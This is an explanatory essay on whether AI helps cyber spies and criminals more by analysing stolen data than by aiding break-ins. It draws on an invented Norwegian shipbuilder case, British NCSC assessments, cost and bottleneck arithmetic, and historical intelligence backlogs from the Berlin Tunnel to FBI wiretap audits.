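# AI and the analysis of stolen data in cyber intrusions and espionage

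## The stages of an intrusion and the claim about AI

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system. Spies and many criminals break in to get information. Once they have copied it, someone has to work out what it says, which parts matter and to whom. Artificial intelligence can help with both the break-in and the analysis. AI models write convincing fake emails and find flaws in software, which helps attackers get in. They also read, translate and summarise text, which helps attackers who have stolen more than anyone has time to read. Which kind of help matters more is an open question.

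The access stage, or breach stage, of an intrusion covers everything an attacker does to get into a system and reach the data, including finding weaknesses, sending fraudulent emails (phishing), using stolen passwords and moving from one machine to another. The analysis stage covers turning the collected data into something usable by sorting, translating, summarising, linking, ranking and judging it.

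### From a phishing email to a minister's desk

In an invented example, Norvane, a Norwegian shipbuilder, is bidding to supply ferries to a foreign port authority. A state-owned yard in another country is also bidding, and that country's trade minister wants to know the lowest price Norvane would accept. The minister asks the country's intelligence service to find out, and the service assigns the job to a team of hackers.

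Defenders describe what the team does next as a kill chain, a sequence of stages. The attacker must complete every stage, so a defender who blocks one stops the attack. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced the model in a 2011 paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The paper focuses on "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-funded, trained groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years.

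Trend Micro's *What Is the Cyber Kill Chain?*, a security vendor's guide, lists seven steps in an intrusion. In reconnaissance, the hackers collect the names and addresses of Norvane's staff. In weaponisation, they hide malicious code in a document that looks like an amendment to the tender. In delivery, they email the document to Norvane's bid manager in a phishing message. In exploitation, the bid manager opens the document and the code runs through a flaw in the word processor. In installation, the code sets up a back door, a hidden way back in. In command and control, the back door connects to a server from which the hackers send it orders. In the seventh step, actions on objectives, the hackers do what they came to do. Here they find an administrator's password on the bid manager's computer, use it to reach the mail server and copy 40 mailboxes, about 600,000 messages, to their own machine.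 Copying data out of a victim's systems is called exfiltration.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The four, all familiar methods, were phishing, exploiting internet-facing applications, misusing valid accounts and exploiting remote services.

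The kill chain ends when the data has been copied, at which point the minister still has no answer. Intelligence services describe the work differently, as an intelligence cycle that runs from setting requirements through collecting, processing and analysing to delivering a result to a decision-maker. The minister's question was the requirement, and the entire kill chain falls within the collecting stage. Each scheme suits its users. Norvane's defenders can block an email or close a back door but can do nothing about what happens later on a foreign server, while a minister judges a spy service by its reports. Anyone who thinks about AI and hacking only in terms of the kill chain will look for AI's influence almost entirely before the theft.

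Suppose that bids close in three weeks and the service can spare six people who read Norwegian. If each reads 1,000 messages a working day, they will have read 90,000 by the deadline, or 15% of the haul. Somebody must therefore decide which messages to read first, which is called triage. Two measures of how well triage works are recall, the share of relevant items that are found, and precision, the share of flagged items that are relevant. If 200 of the 600,000 messages bear on Norvane's lowest price, and a program flags 1,000 messages that include 150 of those 200, its recall is 75% and its precision is 15%. The low precision is tolerable because six readers can check 1,000 messages in a morning. The recall is more worrying, since the one message that settles the matter may be among the 50 that the program missed.

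Triage can also begin before the theft is over. An intruder who cannot copy everything without setting off an alarm has to choose what to copy, which means doing some analysis while still inside the victim's network. Exfiltration is therefore on the border between the two stages.

Some of the remaining work is processing, the mechanical part of the analysis stage, which means decrypting files, transcribing recordings, translating, and building a searchable index. The rest is judgement about what the material means. If Norvane's finance director wrote a figure in an email, for example, an analyst must work out whether it was a real limit, an opening position in an internal argument, or a number the board later overruled.

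Decryption and translation can each fall under more than one stage. If the password to the finance director's spreadsheet is in another stolen message, opening the spreadsheet is clerical work, but finding the password among 600,000 messages is triage. If nobody has the password, breaking the encryption fits better under access, because the attackers have the file but still haven't reached the data in it. Most sentences in a company's mail have one sensible translation, which a machine can supply, but an important sentence may be ambiguous. "Vi kan nok gå ned til 410" means roughly "We can probably go down to 410", but "nok" can express a guess or a reassurance, and a minister who plans to undercut the bid needs to know which. A translator who picks one has already done some of the analyst's job. The classification affects the argument about AI, because if translation counts as analysis,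 the analysis stage includes work that machines do well and already did well before the current generation of models.

Finally, an analyst writes a one-page report for the minister, concluding that Norvane's floor is probably 410 million kroner and that its board has not yet approved that figure.

### Three strengths of the claim

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve without it. It is easy to misjudge from the amount of work the model does. If a model reads all 600,000 messages and finds the finance director's email, but a keyword search for "tender" would have found it in an afternoon, the model has saved about an afternoon. Uplift for the whole operation also depends on its bottleneck, the step that limits what the other steps can achieve. If the team had failed to break into the mail server, faster reading would not have helped the minister.

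With those terms in hand, the claim about AI comes in three strengths.

The modest version of the claim is that AI gives attackers substantial help with analysis. Incidents would support it if investigators recovered an attacker's instructions to a model and could see that the model did work the attacker could not otherwise have finished in time. Experiments could also support it by giving two groups of readers the same emails, letting one group use a model, and comparing recall, precision and hours. Proof that attackers use AI for analysis is weaker evidence than either, since people use many tools that save them little time. Even the modest version would be wrong if ordinary search did about as well, or if checking for the model's mistakes took as much time as the model saved.

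The comparative version of the claim, that AI helps more with analysis than with access, needs a common unit of measurement, and none is perfect. Hours saved can't be calculated for a novice who could never have broken in without AI, because there is no unaided time to compare against. Counting known cases is worse because access leaves more evidence than analysis. Phishing emails and malicious code land on victims' machines, where investigators find them, whereas analysis takes place on the attacker's side. AI developers can see some of that analysis when attackers use models that the developers host. Anthropic, for example, gives groups that it catches misusing its models a GTG number, such as GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of Anthropic's investigations to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. But attackers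 can also download open-weight models, whose parameters are free to copy, and run them where the developer can't see. A tally of incidents could therefore show more AI use in the access stage even if attackers gained more from it in the analysis stage.

The boldest version is that AI changes what attackers can achieve more through analysis than through any other stage. This is a claim about results, and it does not follow from the comparative version. AI might cut the hours spent on analysis by nine tenths and those spent on access by a third, but the faster analysis would add nothing if access was the bottleneck. A modest saving at the bottleneck can matter more than a huge one elsewhere. The cleanest test would give four matched teams AI for neither stage, for access only, for analysis only, or for both, and count the useful reports each team delivers. No agency is likely to publish such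 a trial with real targets. A more realistic sign would be a change in what attackers steal. If they began to take the mail of thousands of small firms, which nobody would previously have had the staff to read, and then used its contents, the natural explanation would be that analysis now took much less labor.

### The British assessments of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC made an official version of the claim in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024 and covering the following two years. It wrote that AI "will almost certainly make cyber attacks against the UK more impactful" because attackers would be able to analyse exfiltrated data faster and more effectively, and would use that data to train AI models. The first reason concerns the analysis stage, while the second concerns later break-ins, since the NCSC expected better training data to make operations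 faster and more precise.

"Almost certainly" has a fixed meaning here. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale that British analysts use: "almost certain" means about 95% or higher, "highly likely" about 80 to 90%, "likely" about 55 to 75%, and a "realistic possibility" about 40 to just under 50%. The NCSC used a weaker term for the mechanism, judging it "highly likely" that AI's ability to summarise data quickly would let attackers identify high-value assets to examine and copy. The two judgements are compatible because they differ in scope, but the more specific one is given the lower probability.

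Neither figure measures the size of the effect or the quality of the evidence. An attacker could be 95% certain to gain from AI and still gain very little. The UK government uses a separate rating of analytical confidence (high, moderate or low) for how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. The NCSC gave no such rating for its judgements in 2024 or 2025. It described its sources in general terms, as a mix of classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and published no cases of attackers using AI on stolen data.

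On the ranking of stages the 2024 assessment was more forthcoming. The NCSC wrote that AI would "primarily" help attackers with social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. It also graded the expected uplift for three classes of attacker, on a scale rising from minimal through moderate to plain "uplift" and then significant uplift:

| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers, opportunists, hacktivists |
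|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (between machines) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The table has no row for analysis, although the NCSC had named it as a reason why attacks would do more damage. The nearest entry is exfiltration, which has the second-highest grade for every class of attacker. The NCSC may have counted the choice of what to steal under that heading, but it did not explain the grade. When it later summarised this assessment in a press release for its 2024 Annual Review, the NCSC mentioned three uses of AI: reconnaissance, social engineering and analysis of exfiltrated data.

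The NCSC published the second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, called it a newly declassified intelligence assessment. The NCSC now presented as current what had been a forecast, judging that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" in five areas: reconnaissance of victims, research into vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, social engineering, basic malware, and processing exfiltrated data.

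The NCSC also changed its verb. In 2024 it said attackers would "analyse" stolen data, and in 2025 it said they were "processing" it, without defining the word. If the NCSC meant processing in the narrow sense, its judgement would hold even if attackers only ran stolen documents through a translator. But it may equally have used the word loosely to mean the whole analysis stage. The 2025 assessment does not mention the subject again.

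The NCSC wrote that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which means finding flaws in software and writing code to take advantage of them. Sixteen months earlier, the agency had expected this work to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, with only limited uplift for attackers who were already capable. Vulnerability research thus replaced social engineering at the top of the agency's ranking, and both belong to the access stage.

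The two assessments support the modest version of the claim, but outsiders cannot check the evidence behind them. They do not support the comparative version, and their rankings count somewhat against it, though the NCSC never graded analysis on the scale it used for everything else. There is slight support for the boldest version in 2024, when the agency linked AI-assisted access mainly to a greater number of successful attacks and AI-assisted analysis to greater damage. The NCSC also advises organisations on how to keep attackers out, so it has a practical reason to focus on access regardless of where AI helps attackers most.

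That emphasis has since grown. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest annual review, the NCSC judged that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger lay in old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it linked to cheap, capable open models and to software agents that search continuously for a way in (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC can see these searches increase because they are easy to detect, but it has no comparable way to observe a model reading stolen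 mail on an attacker's own machine.

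## When analysis, not access, limits what a spy learns

Faster analysis changes what a spy learns only if analysis is the bottleneck, and some simple arithmetic shows when it is. Suppose that an intelligence service acquires A items a month and can examine C of them, and that a share r of the items is useful. If its analysts read in no particular order, the number of useful items they find each month is

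U = r × min(A, C)

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. While A is below C, the analysts run out of things to read, and every extra break-in yields more intelligence. Once A exceeds C, extra material joins a pile that nobody gets to, and U stops rising.

The spy service that stole messages from Norvane, the invented shipbuilder, is far past that point. Its six readers can read 90,000 messages in the three weeks (C), and 200 in every 600,000 are useful (r), so they can expect to find 30 useful messages. If the hackers copied another 600,000 messages of the same quality from a second mail server, the readers would still find about 30. With six more readers, they would find about 60.

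Triage raises the useful share among the items that analysts examine. Call that higher share P, the precision of the triage program, and call its recall R. The program can pass on at most R × r × A useful items, and the analysts can check at most C items, of which a share P is useful, so

U = min(R × r × A, P × C)

With the triage program from the Norvane example, readers find 150 useful messages in a morning of checking, five times as many as in three weeks of unsorted reading. They then have time to spare, so breaking into a second mail server would give them another 150. Because better triage makes break-ins more valuable, AI's help with analysis and its help with access reinforce each other, which makes it harder to separate their contributions to the gain.

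### How far one faster step speeds up the whole

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the work allows. If a step takes a share p of the total labour and a tool makes it k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here 1 − p is the share of labour that the tool does not affect, and p/k is the labour left in the step it speeds up. Suppose that reading and sorting take 70% of an operation's labour and a model does them 20 times faster. The operation then needs 0.30 + 0.035 = 0.335 of the original labour, so it runs about 3 times faster. If the step takes only 10% of the labour, the same 20-fold speed-up leaves 0.905 of the original, and the operation runs about 1.1 times faster.

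These shares are illustrative. The real ones are poorly known because intelligence services do not publish how they divide their labour between breaking in and reading. Some evidence on k comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), in which researchers gave models simulated social media posts and asked them to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. The median sample was 37,000 words long, which Anthropic estimated would take a human analyst 2.5 hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes, roughly 14 times faster.

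The overall gain depends much more on p, the share of labour spent on analysis, than on the exact value of k, the factor by which AI speeds up that analysis. With p at 70%, a 14-fold speed-up makes the operation 2.9 times faster, and a model that read instantly would make it only 3.3 times faster. With k at 20, the operation becomes 1.9 times faster if analysis takes half the labour and 6.9 times faster if it takes nine tenths. Outsiders would therefore learn more about AI's effect from one intelligence service's staffing breakdown than from another speed test.

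The closest published figures come from American litigation, where each side must search its own records for relevant documents and hand them over, a process called e-discovery. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras for RAND, a US research institute, examined e-discovery costs in 57 cases from eight very large companies. Collecting the documents typically accounted for 8% of the cost, processing them 19%, and reviewing them 73%. With those shares, a 20-fold saving on review would cut the total cost by a factor of 3.3, while a 20-fold saving on collection would cut it by a factor of less than 1.1. However, the companies were not a representative sample, and 8% is probably much too low for a hacking operation, which has to break into systems to collect files.

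### The price of reading a million emails

A million emails of 300 words each contain 300 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years' work for one analyst. That speed is realistic, since Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average for English non-fiction at 238. But the estimate leaves no time for thinking or taking notes. RAND reported that legal reviewers worked at rates somewhat above 50 documents an hour, with the most optimistic claims reaching about 100. At those rates, a million documents would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Norvane's readers, at 1,000 messages a day each, are unusually quick by that standard.

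A lawyer reviewing documents remotely most often costs $25 to $40 an hour, according to a survey of 53 people in the industry in ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026). At those rates, 20,000 hours of review would cost $500,000 to $800,000. This gives a rough sense of the expense for an intelligence service, though its analysts cost different amounts and it may be unable to hire ten more readers of Norwegian at any price.

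AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate rates for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes). Anthropic's *Pricing* equates 10 kilobytes of text with about 2,500 tokens, so a 300-word email is roughly 450 tokens. If the model writes a 50-token assessment of each email, processing a million emails takes 450 million tokens of input and 50 million of output.

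| Reader | Rate | Cost of a million emails |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers working remotely | $25–40 an hour | $500,000–800,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 in, $40 out per million tokens | $5,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 in, $20 out | $2,800 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 in, $0.50 out | $70 |

Anthropic halves these prices for customers who can wait for their results. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku 5.5. The estimate depends heavily on how much the model writes. If it reasons for 500 tokens about each email, the bill rises to about $300 with Haiku and $23,600 with Fable. Even then, the lawyers cost at least 20 times as much.

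Researchers who have run such jobs report costs in the same range. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, searched half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, for passwords and other secrets. They put the cost at $60 to $100 with the cheap models of the time, and at several thousand dollars with the strongest model they used. *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which compared people and models on legal invoices, reports a cost of $4.17 to $4.47 per invoice for human reviewers and at most 13 cents for any of the models.

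However, comparing a model with people who read every word overstates how much it helps an attacker, because an attacker without AI would not read every word. Carlini and colleagues could search the Enron mail for simple patterns such as card numbers with an older tool for $1.50, although the tool missed many of the passwords that a language model found. RAND described software that learned from lawyers' decisions on sample documents and then scored the rest. One study it cited estimated that such software would have saved about 80% of the lawyers' hours. An attacker with that 2012 technology would need about 4,000 hours to review the million emails, which would cost $100,000 to $160,000. Compared with that software, a current model still saves a great deal, but only about a fifth of what it saves compared with people reading every word.

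The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, and had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At these two rates, the $5,600 job would cost about $430 or $1,200 a year from now. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games such as chess, so they are an imperfect guide to the price of reading mail. The rate also varies a lot by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

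### When an archive is worth reading

An attacker should read an archive when the expected value of its contents exceeds the cost of reading it. If an archive of N items has a probability q of containing a secret worth V, and examining one item costs c, the break-even rule is

q × V > c × N

If a million emails have a 1% chance of containing one valuable secret, that secret would have to be worth more than $50 million to justify reading them all at the lawyers' lowest rate. The figure falls to $560,000 with Fable 5.2 and to $7,000 with Haiku 5.5, if Haiku could recognise the secret. The same calculation applies to legitimate businesses. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* presents "large-scale document analysis" as work that lower prices can make economical to run broadly.

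If the attacker has yet to steal the archive, the cost of the break-in, b, belongs on the right-hand side too:

q × V > b + c × N

Carlini and colleagues use a similar formula for criminals. They take the profit per victim, after the cost of turning that victim's data into money, multiply it by the number of victims, and subtract the cost of finding a vulnerability and writing the code to exploit it. They argue that as long as turning data into money takes human labour, criminals must choose between studying a few rich victims closely and treating millions alike, for example by encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom. An AI model could let criminals study millions of victims closely, so Carlini and colleagues tested one on extortion tailored to each victim.

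Poorer targets therefore become worth robbing. Suppose a small firm has 10,000 emails, breaking in costs $200, and the emails are worth an expected $1,000 to a thief. Reading them at lawyers' rates would cost at least $5,000, so a rational thief would leave the firm alone. With Fable, the reading costs $56 and the thief can expect to make about $740. The break-in is now most of the thief's cost, so a cheaper break-in could save more than cheaper reading.

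Cheaper analysis can also make data that attackers stole years ago worth reading. They have already paid for the break-in, so b no longer counts and only the reading cost matters. A hoard of a million messages with an expected value of $20,000 was not worth reading at $500,000, but it is at $5,600. The attackers can profit from it without another break-in, so the victim has no new intrusion to detect. Because storage is cheap, falling analysis costs also give attackers a reason to keep material that they cannot yet afford to read.

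The sources disagree about whether limited capacity for analysis matters for states, which hold the largest hoards of stolen data, including the US government personnel records stolen in the 2010s. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis, arguing that they "already have all the resource they could need". Anthropic expects AI to help well-resourced actors make full use of "previously underutilized data holdings", and argues that the cost of analysts' labour protects many people from intelligence services more than secrecy does. Neither measured how much stolen data a state has left unanalysed. Anthropic has the better argument about data already stolen, because Carlini and colleagues based their view largely on the models of early 2025 being worse than human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which affects access rather than analysis. A large budget also does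 not ensure that a service can analyse everything it collects, since it can spend the money on collecting more.

### Overlapping steps, stale secrets and moving bottlenecks

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of an operation happen one after another. That suits a single urgent question, such as the minister's about Norvane. In a permanent intelligence service, hackers break into new networks while linguists read last month's mail, and neither group can do the other's job. Suppose the hackers deliver 100,000 messages a month and the linguists can read 10,000. An AI model that multiplied reading capacity by 20 would raise it to 200,000, enough to read all 100,000 messages, which is 10 times as many as before. Amdahl's law gave a threefold gain for the same speed-up. Giving the AI to the hackers instead would add nothing, because the linguists already have more than they can read.

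The formulas also treat A and r as fixed, but analysis can change both. An intruder who can sort files while still inside a network copies fewer, more useful ones. Readers do not always recognise a useful item when they see it, and models also make mistakes, so checking their output adds work.

Stolen material also loses value with age, sometimes all at once. Norvane's lowest price is worth a great deal until the bids close and almost nothing the next day, so a later fall in AI prices won't help a service that missed the deadline. Passwords last until their owners change them, while birth dates, family ties and medical histories can stay useful for decades. Material that ages gradually can become worth reading later if reading costs fall faster than its value. If a hoard loses half its value every year while reading gets 13 times cheaper, the ratio of value to cost improves 6.5-fold a year.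 A hoard worth a hundredth of its reading cost today would then break even in about two and a half years. If reading costs fell at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would take more than five.

Once AI has relieved one bottleneck, another step becomes the limit. The service that has 100,000 messages and can read 200,000 is now limited by how much its hackers steal, so it should spend its next dollar on break-ins. The new limit may also be another part of the analysis. If Haiku reads a million emails for $70 and flags 1,000 for a person to check, the checking costs $500 to $800 at lawyers' rates, several times as much as the model. *Learning from Litigation* (2024) describes this problem in e-discovery, where AI tools had cut the cost of review to about $0.002 a document but still flagged many documents for people to read. The limit may also be how much the person who asked the question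 can read. If a minister reads 20 reports a month, a service that learns to write 500 gains little unless it also gets better at choosing which 20 to send.

In legal e-discovery, the bottleneck has been slow to shift away from document review. RAND thought in 2012 that software could cut spending on review by three quarters, to about the level of spending on processing. But market reviews cited in *Learning from Litigation* put review at about 66% of e-discovery spending in 2023, not far below the 73% RAND found, though the two figures come from different samples. RAND had warned that law firms could lose income if they used the software and that no court had clearly approved its use. A spy service faces neither obstacle, so its bottleneck could shift faster.

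## Intelligence services that collected more than they could read

Intelligence services rarely publish how much of the material they collect goes unread. Most public evidence comes from the United States and Britain, through declassified histories, inquiries into surprise attacks, audits and leaks. These sources overrepresent failures, because legislators seldom hold hearings on agencies that keep up with their material. Most of the cases involve wiretaps, radio interception or drones, and the only hacking operations among them are the thefts attributed to China in the 2010s. Even so, the sources show whether services collect more than they can analyse, and which step fell short. The step matters because AI helps much more with transcribing and translating than with judging what a message means.

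### 50,000 reels from the Berlin Tunnel

In the mid-1950s, American and British intelligence dug a 1,476-foot tunnel from West Berlin under the border and tapped three cables that carried Soviet and East German telephone and telegraph traffic. The taps worked for 11 months and 11 days, until crews repairing a waterlogged cable found them in April 1956. By then the recorders had used about 50,000 reels of magnetic tape weighing some 25 tons, according to *The Berlin Tunnel Operation* (1968), a declassified internal CIA history.

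The planners had at first provided staff and equipment for only about a tenth of the material they expected. The history's author, who had worked on the project, conceded that this was perhaps overly cautious. But nobody had ever dug so far in secret to reach a target two inches wide, and some officials doubted it could work. A service that limits staff and equipment because an operation might fail will start with a backlog whenever the operation succeeds.

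Adding staff later was hard. The telephone calls were largely in Russian, and the planners wanted linguists with near-native fluency. Most people that fluent were natives, whom the CIA would not clear for the project, so the agency searched the personnel file of every employee who claimed any Russian or German, tested the candidates and trained them intensively. It never found as many linguists as it needed. At their peaks, a joint centre in London employed 317 people on the telephone calls, and one in Washington employed 350 on the telegraph traffic.

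The Washington staff completely transcribed 29,000 six-hour reels of teletype, each of which could hold about 216 hours of messages because it recorded many circuits at once. The CIA's communications office had built equipment that separated the circuits and printed the messages as text. The London staff worked on voice recordings, which people had to listen to. They transcribed 368,000 Soviet conversations in full, but processed only 5,500 of the 13,500 German voice reels they received. The other 8,000 reels held up to 16,000 hours of recordings. There were too few listeners who knew the right language and could pass a security check.

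The two centres kept working through the backlog until 30 September 1958, 29 months after the taps went dead. In all, the tunnel yielded 1,750 reports and 90,000 translated messages or conversations.

The delay seems to have done less harm than one would expect from those figures. Two to four people at the Berlin site monitored the circuits and scanned the most productive ones for urgent items, which they wired to Washington and London every day. In October 1955 the CIA learned from the tunnel that the Soviets had decided to set up an East German army, early enough to tell American diplomats at a conference in Geneva. US Army intelligence called the taps its best source of early warning of a Soviet attack. Much of the rest consisted of names, unit locations and organisation charts, which go out of date slowly. In February 1958 the CIA's scientific intelligence office was still praising what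 the taps had revealed about atomic energy activities in East Germany, including shipments of uranium ore.

A handful of people doing triage thus caught at least some of the most time-sensitive intelligence. Machine transcription would have helped mainly with the less urgent material and the unprocessed German reels. The contents of those reels are unknown, so the loss could be trivial or large.

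### The Honolulu messages of 1941

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers could read much of its diplomatic traffic. They gave priority to Purple, the cipher machine that Japan's embassies used for their most sensitive messages, and often produced a translation within a day or two. Messages from Japan's consulate in Honolulu, which used simpler codes, had a lower priority, and some listening posts sent their intercepts to Washington by mail. The joint congressional committee that investigated the attack published the messages in 1946, with the dates when the Army or Navy translated them.

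| Message | Sent | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo asks the consulate to report warships by area of the harbour | 24 September | 9 October |
| Tokyo asks about balloons over the harbour and nets around the warships | 2 December | 30 December |
| The consulate reports no balloons and a good chance for a surprise attack | 6 December | 8 December |

The Americans had intercepted all three messages and could break the codes, but they lacked the staff to decode and translate everything promptly, so they prioritized traffic by the code it came in. The rule was sensible because ambassadors usually know more than consuls, but the strongest hints about the target were in the consular traffic. A machine that translated every message on arrival would have made the rule unnecessary.

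It is much less clear that faster translation would have prevented the surprise. The September message was available in English almost two months before the attack, but the officers who read it did not conclude that Japan planned a raid. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter later made this failure of judgement famous. The Japanese navy knew the plan, but the Americans could barely read its code at the time, so the problem there was access rather than translation speed.

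### Two messages on the eve of 11 September

Sixty years later, on 10 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, intercepted two messages in Arabic that it did not translate until 12 September, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. Anonymous sources told CBS News that one message said "tomorrow is zero hour" and the other "the match begins tomorrow".

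Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, told Congress in his *Statement for the Record* (2002) that the agency had been unable to report the messages sooner "because of the processing involved". He said this processing includes identifying the language of a call, and that people in some places switch between several languages within one conversation. The agency may also have to handle recordings in batches, and it must choose whether to start with the oldest or the newest.

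Hayden also asked, without answering, whether the order of work had changed at 8:46 on the morning of 11 September, when the first plane hit. If it had, two days was faster than normal, and the messages might have waited much longer in an ordinary week. Shane and Sabar (2002), reporters for the *Baltimore Sun*, wrote that experts believed analysts had been able to find and understand the two messages only because of the attacks. If the experts were right, the NSA lacked a way to pick out the right messages as well as enough people to translate them, and adding translators alone would have helped only modestly.

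The congressional Joint Inquiry into the attacks found a wider shortage. Its *Final Report* (2002) described backlogs of untranslated material across the intelligence agencies, too few linguists, and a readiness level of only 30% in the languages that mattered most for terrorism. Hayden's testimony suggests how the NSA fell behind. During the 1990s the agency lost about a third of its staff and a similar share of its budget. Over the same decade, international telephone traffic rose from 38 billion minutes a year to more than 100 billion, and the number of mobile phones rose from 16 million to 741 million. International call minutes per NSA employee therefore roughly quadrupled. The agency never tried to collect all those calls, but its staff had far more to choose from.

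Those who remained were also working to some 1,500 formal requirements, from which the NSA had derived almost 200,000 specific items of information that its customers wanted. A list that long is little help to an analyst deciding what to read first.

The two messages are nonetheless a weak example of harm from slow analysis. As Hayden pointed out, they gave no time, place or method, and did not mention aircraft. Instant translation would have given officials two more warnings that something was imminent. The NSA had already reported more than 30 that summer, and none had matched an actual attack.

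A less famous episode makes a better case for machine help. After the attacks, CIA staff went back through more than 1,500 classified reports that they had never passed to the State Department for its watchlist, which border officials used to keep suspected terrorists out. They identified 150 suspects and added 58 names to the list. The agency already had the reports but made the job a priority only after the attacks. Software is good at extracting names from text and checking them against a list.

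### The FBI's unheard recordings

Auditors measured the FBI's backlog three times, which is unusual. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the FBI records the communications of suspected spies and terrorists, many of whom don't speak English. Linguists hear the recordings first and decide what to pass on. They listen for code words and hints, because people who suspect a wiretap avoid speaking plainly.

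After the 2001 attacks, funding for the FBI's language programme rose from $21.5 million in the 2001 fiscal year to nearly $70 million in 2004, and the number of linguists rose from 883 to 1,214. But the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), found that between 2001 and 2003 annual audio collection in the main counterterrorism languages also grew, by 45%, and the number of pages of text more than sextupled. The FBI told the auditors that nearly 24% of its current intercepts in counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases went unmonitored.

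A year later, the auditors wrote *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). A third audit followed in 2009, and the inspector general, Glenn Fine, summarised it for Congress in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2010). Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, published the third audit's totals for audio.

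| Audit | Audio collected (hours) | Unreviewed (hours) | Linguists | Time to hire a contract linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.6 million | 479,000 | 1,214 | 13 months |
| 2005 | 2.5 million | 708,000 | 1,338 | 16 months |
| 2009 | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 1,298 | 19 months |

The FBI processed more audio every year, and the unreviewed share fell slightly, from 29% to 25%, but the number of unheard hours more than doubled.

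The FBI could have kept its backlog of recordings from growing with roughly 120 more contract linguists, a tenth of the linguist workforce. Between the end of 2003 and March 2005, the backlog grew by about 229,000 hours, or 183,000 hours a year. The contract linguists on these cases worked an average of 29 hours a week, or about 1,500 hours a year. This estimate assumes that the additional linguists would have known the right languages and listened without pausing, even to take notes.

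The FBI could not easily find those 120 people. When its director appealed for linguists in September 2001, more than 20,000 people applied within a month. Language tests, polygraphs and background checks then eliminated over 90% of the applicants the FBI processed. According to Fine, the FBI met its hiring targets in only 2 of 14 critical languages in fiscal year 2008. Machine transcription can remedy this kind of shortage because software needs no background check and an agency can run more copies of it within a day.

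The FBI also had trouble storing recordings and getting them to linguists on time. Its recording systems had limited storage and automatically deleted old files to make room for new ones. In three of the eight offices that the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General tested in 2004, the systems may have deleted al-Qaeda recordings before anyone had heard them. Archive copies existed, but they had no labels showing which recordings a linguist had reviewed. FBI policy required linguists to review al-Qaeda recordings within 12 hours, but in April 2004, 36% of those that field offices forwarded to the headquarters translation centre took more than 12 hours to arrive.

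The FBI disputed what the backlog meant. It told the auditors that its systems could not filter out noise, and that in many counterintelligence cases it stored recordings to translate only if another lead made them relevant. It also said that the raw totals counted some recordings twice. After removing duplicates and recordings from inactive cases, it put the counterterrorism audio backlog at 4,770 hours in September 2008, compared with a raw figure of nearly 47,000. Fine thought the truth lay in between. The Department of Justice (2010) added that the FBI reviewed more than 99% of its counterterrorism audio. It acknowledged that the bureau could not review all its counterintelligence audio, which made up more than 80% of FISA recordings, and said the bureau used automated tools to choose which electronic files linguists should review.

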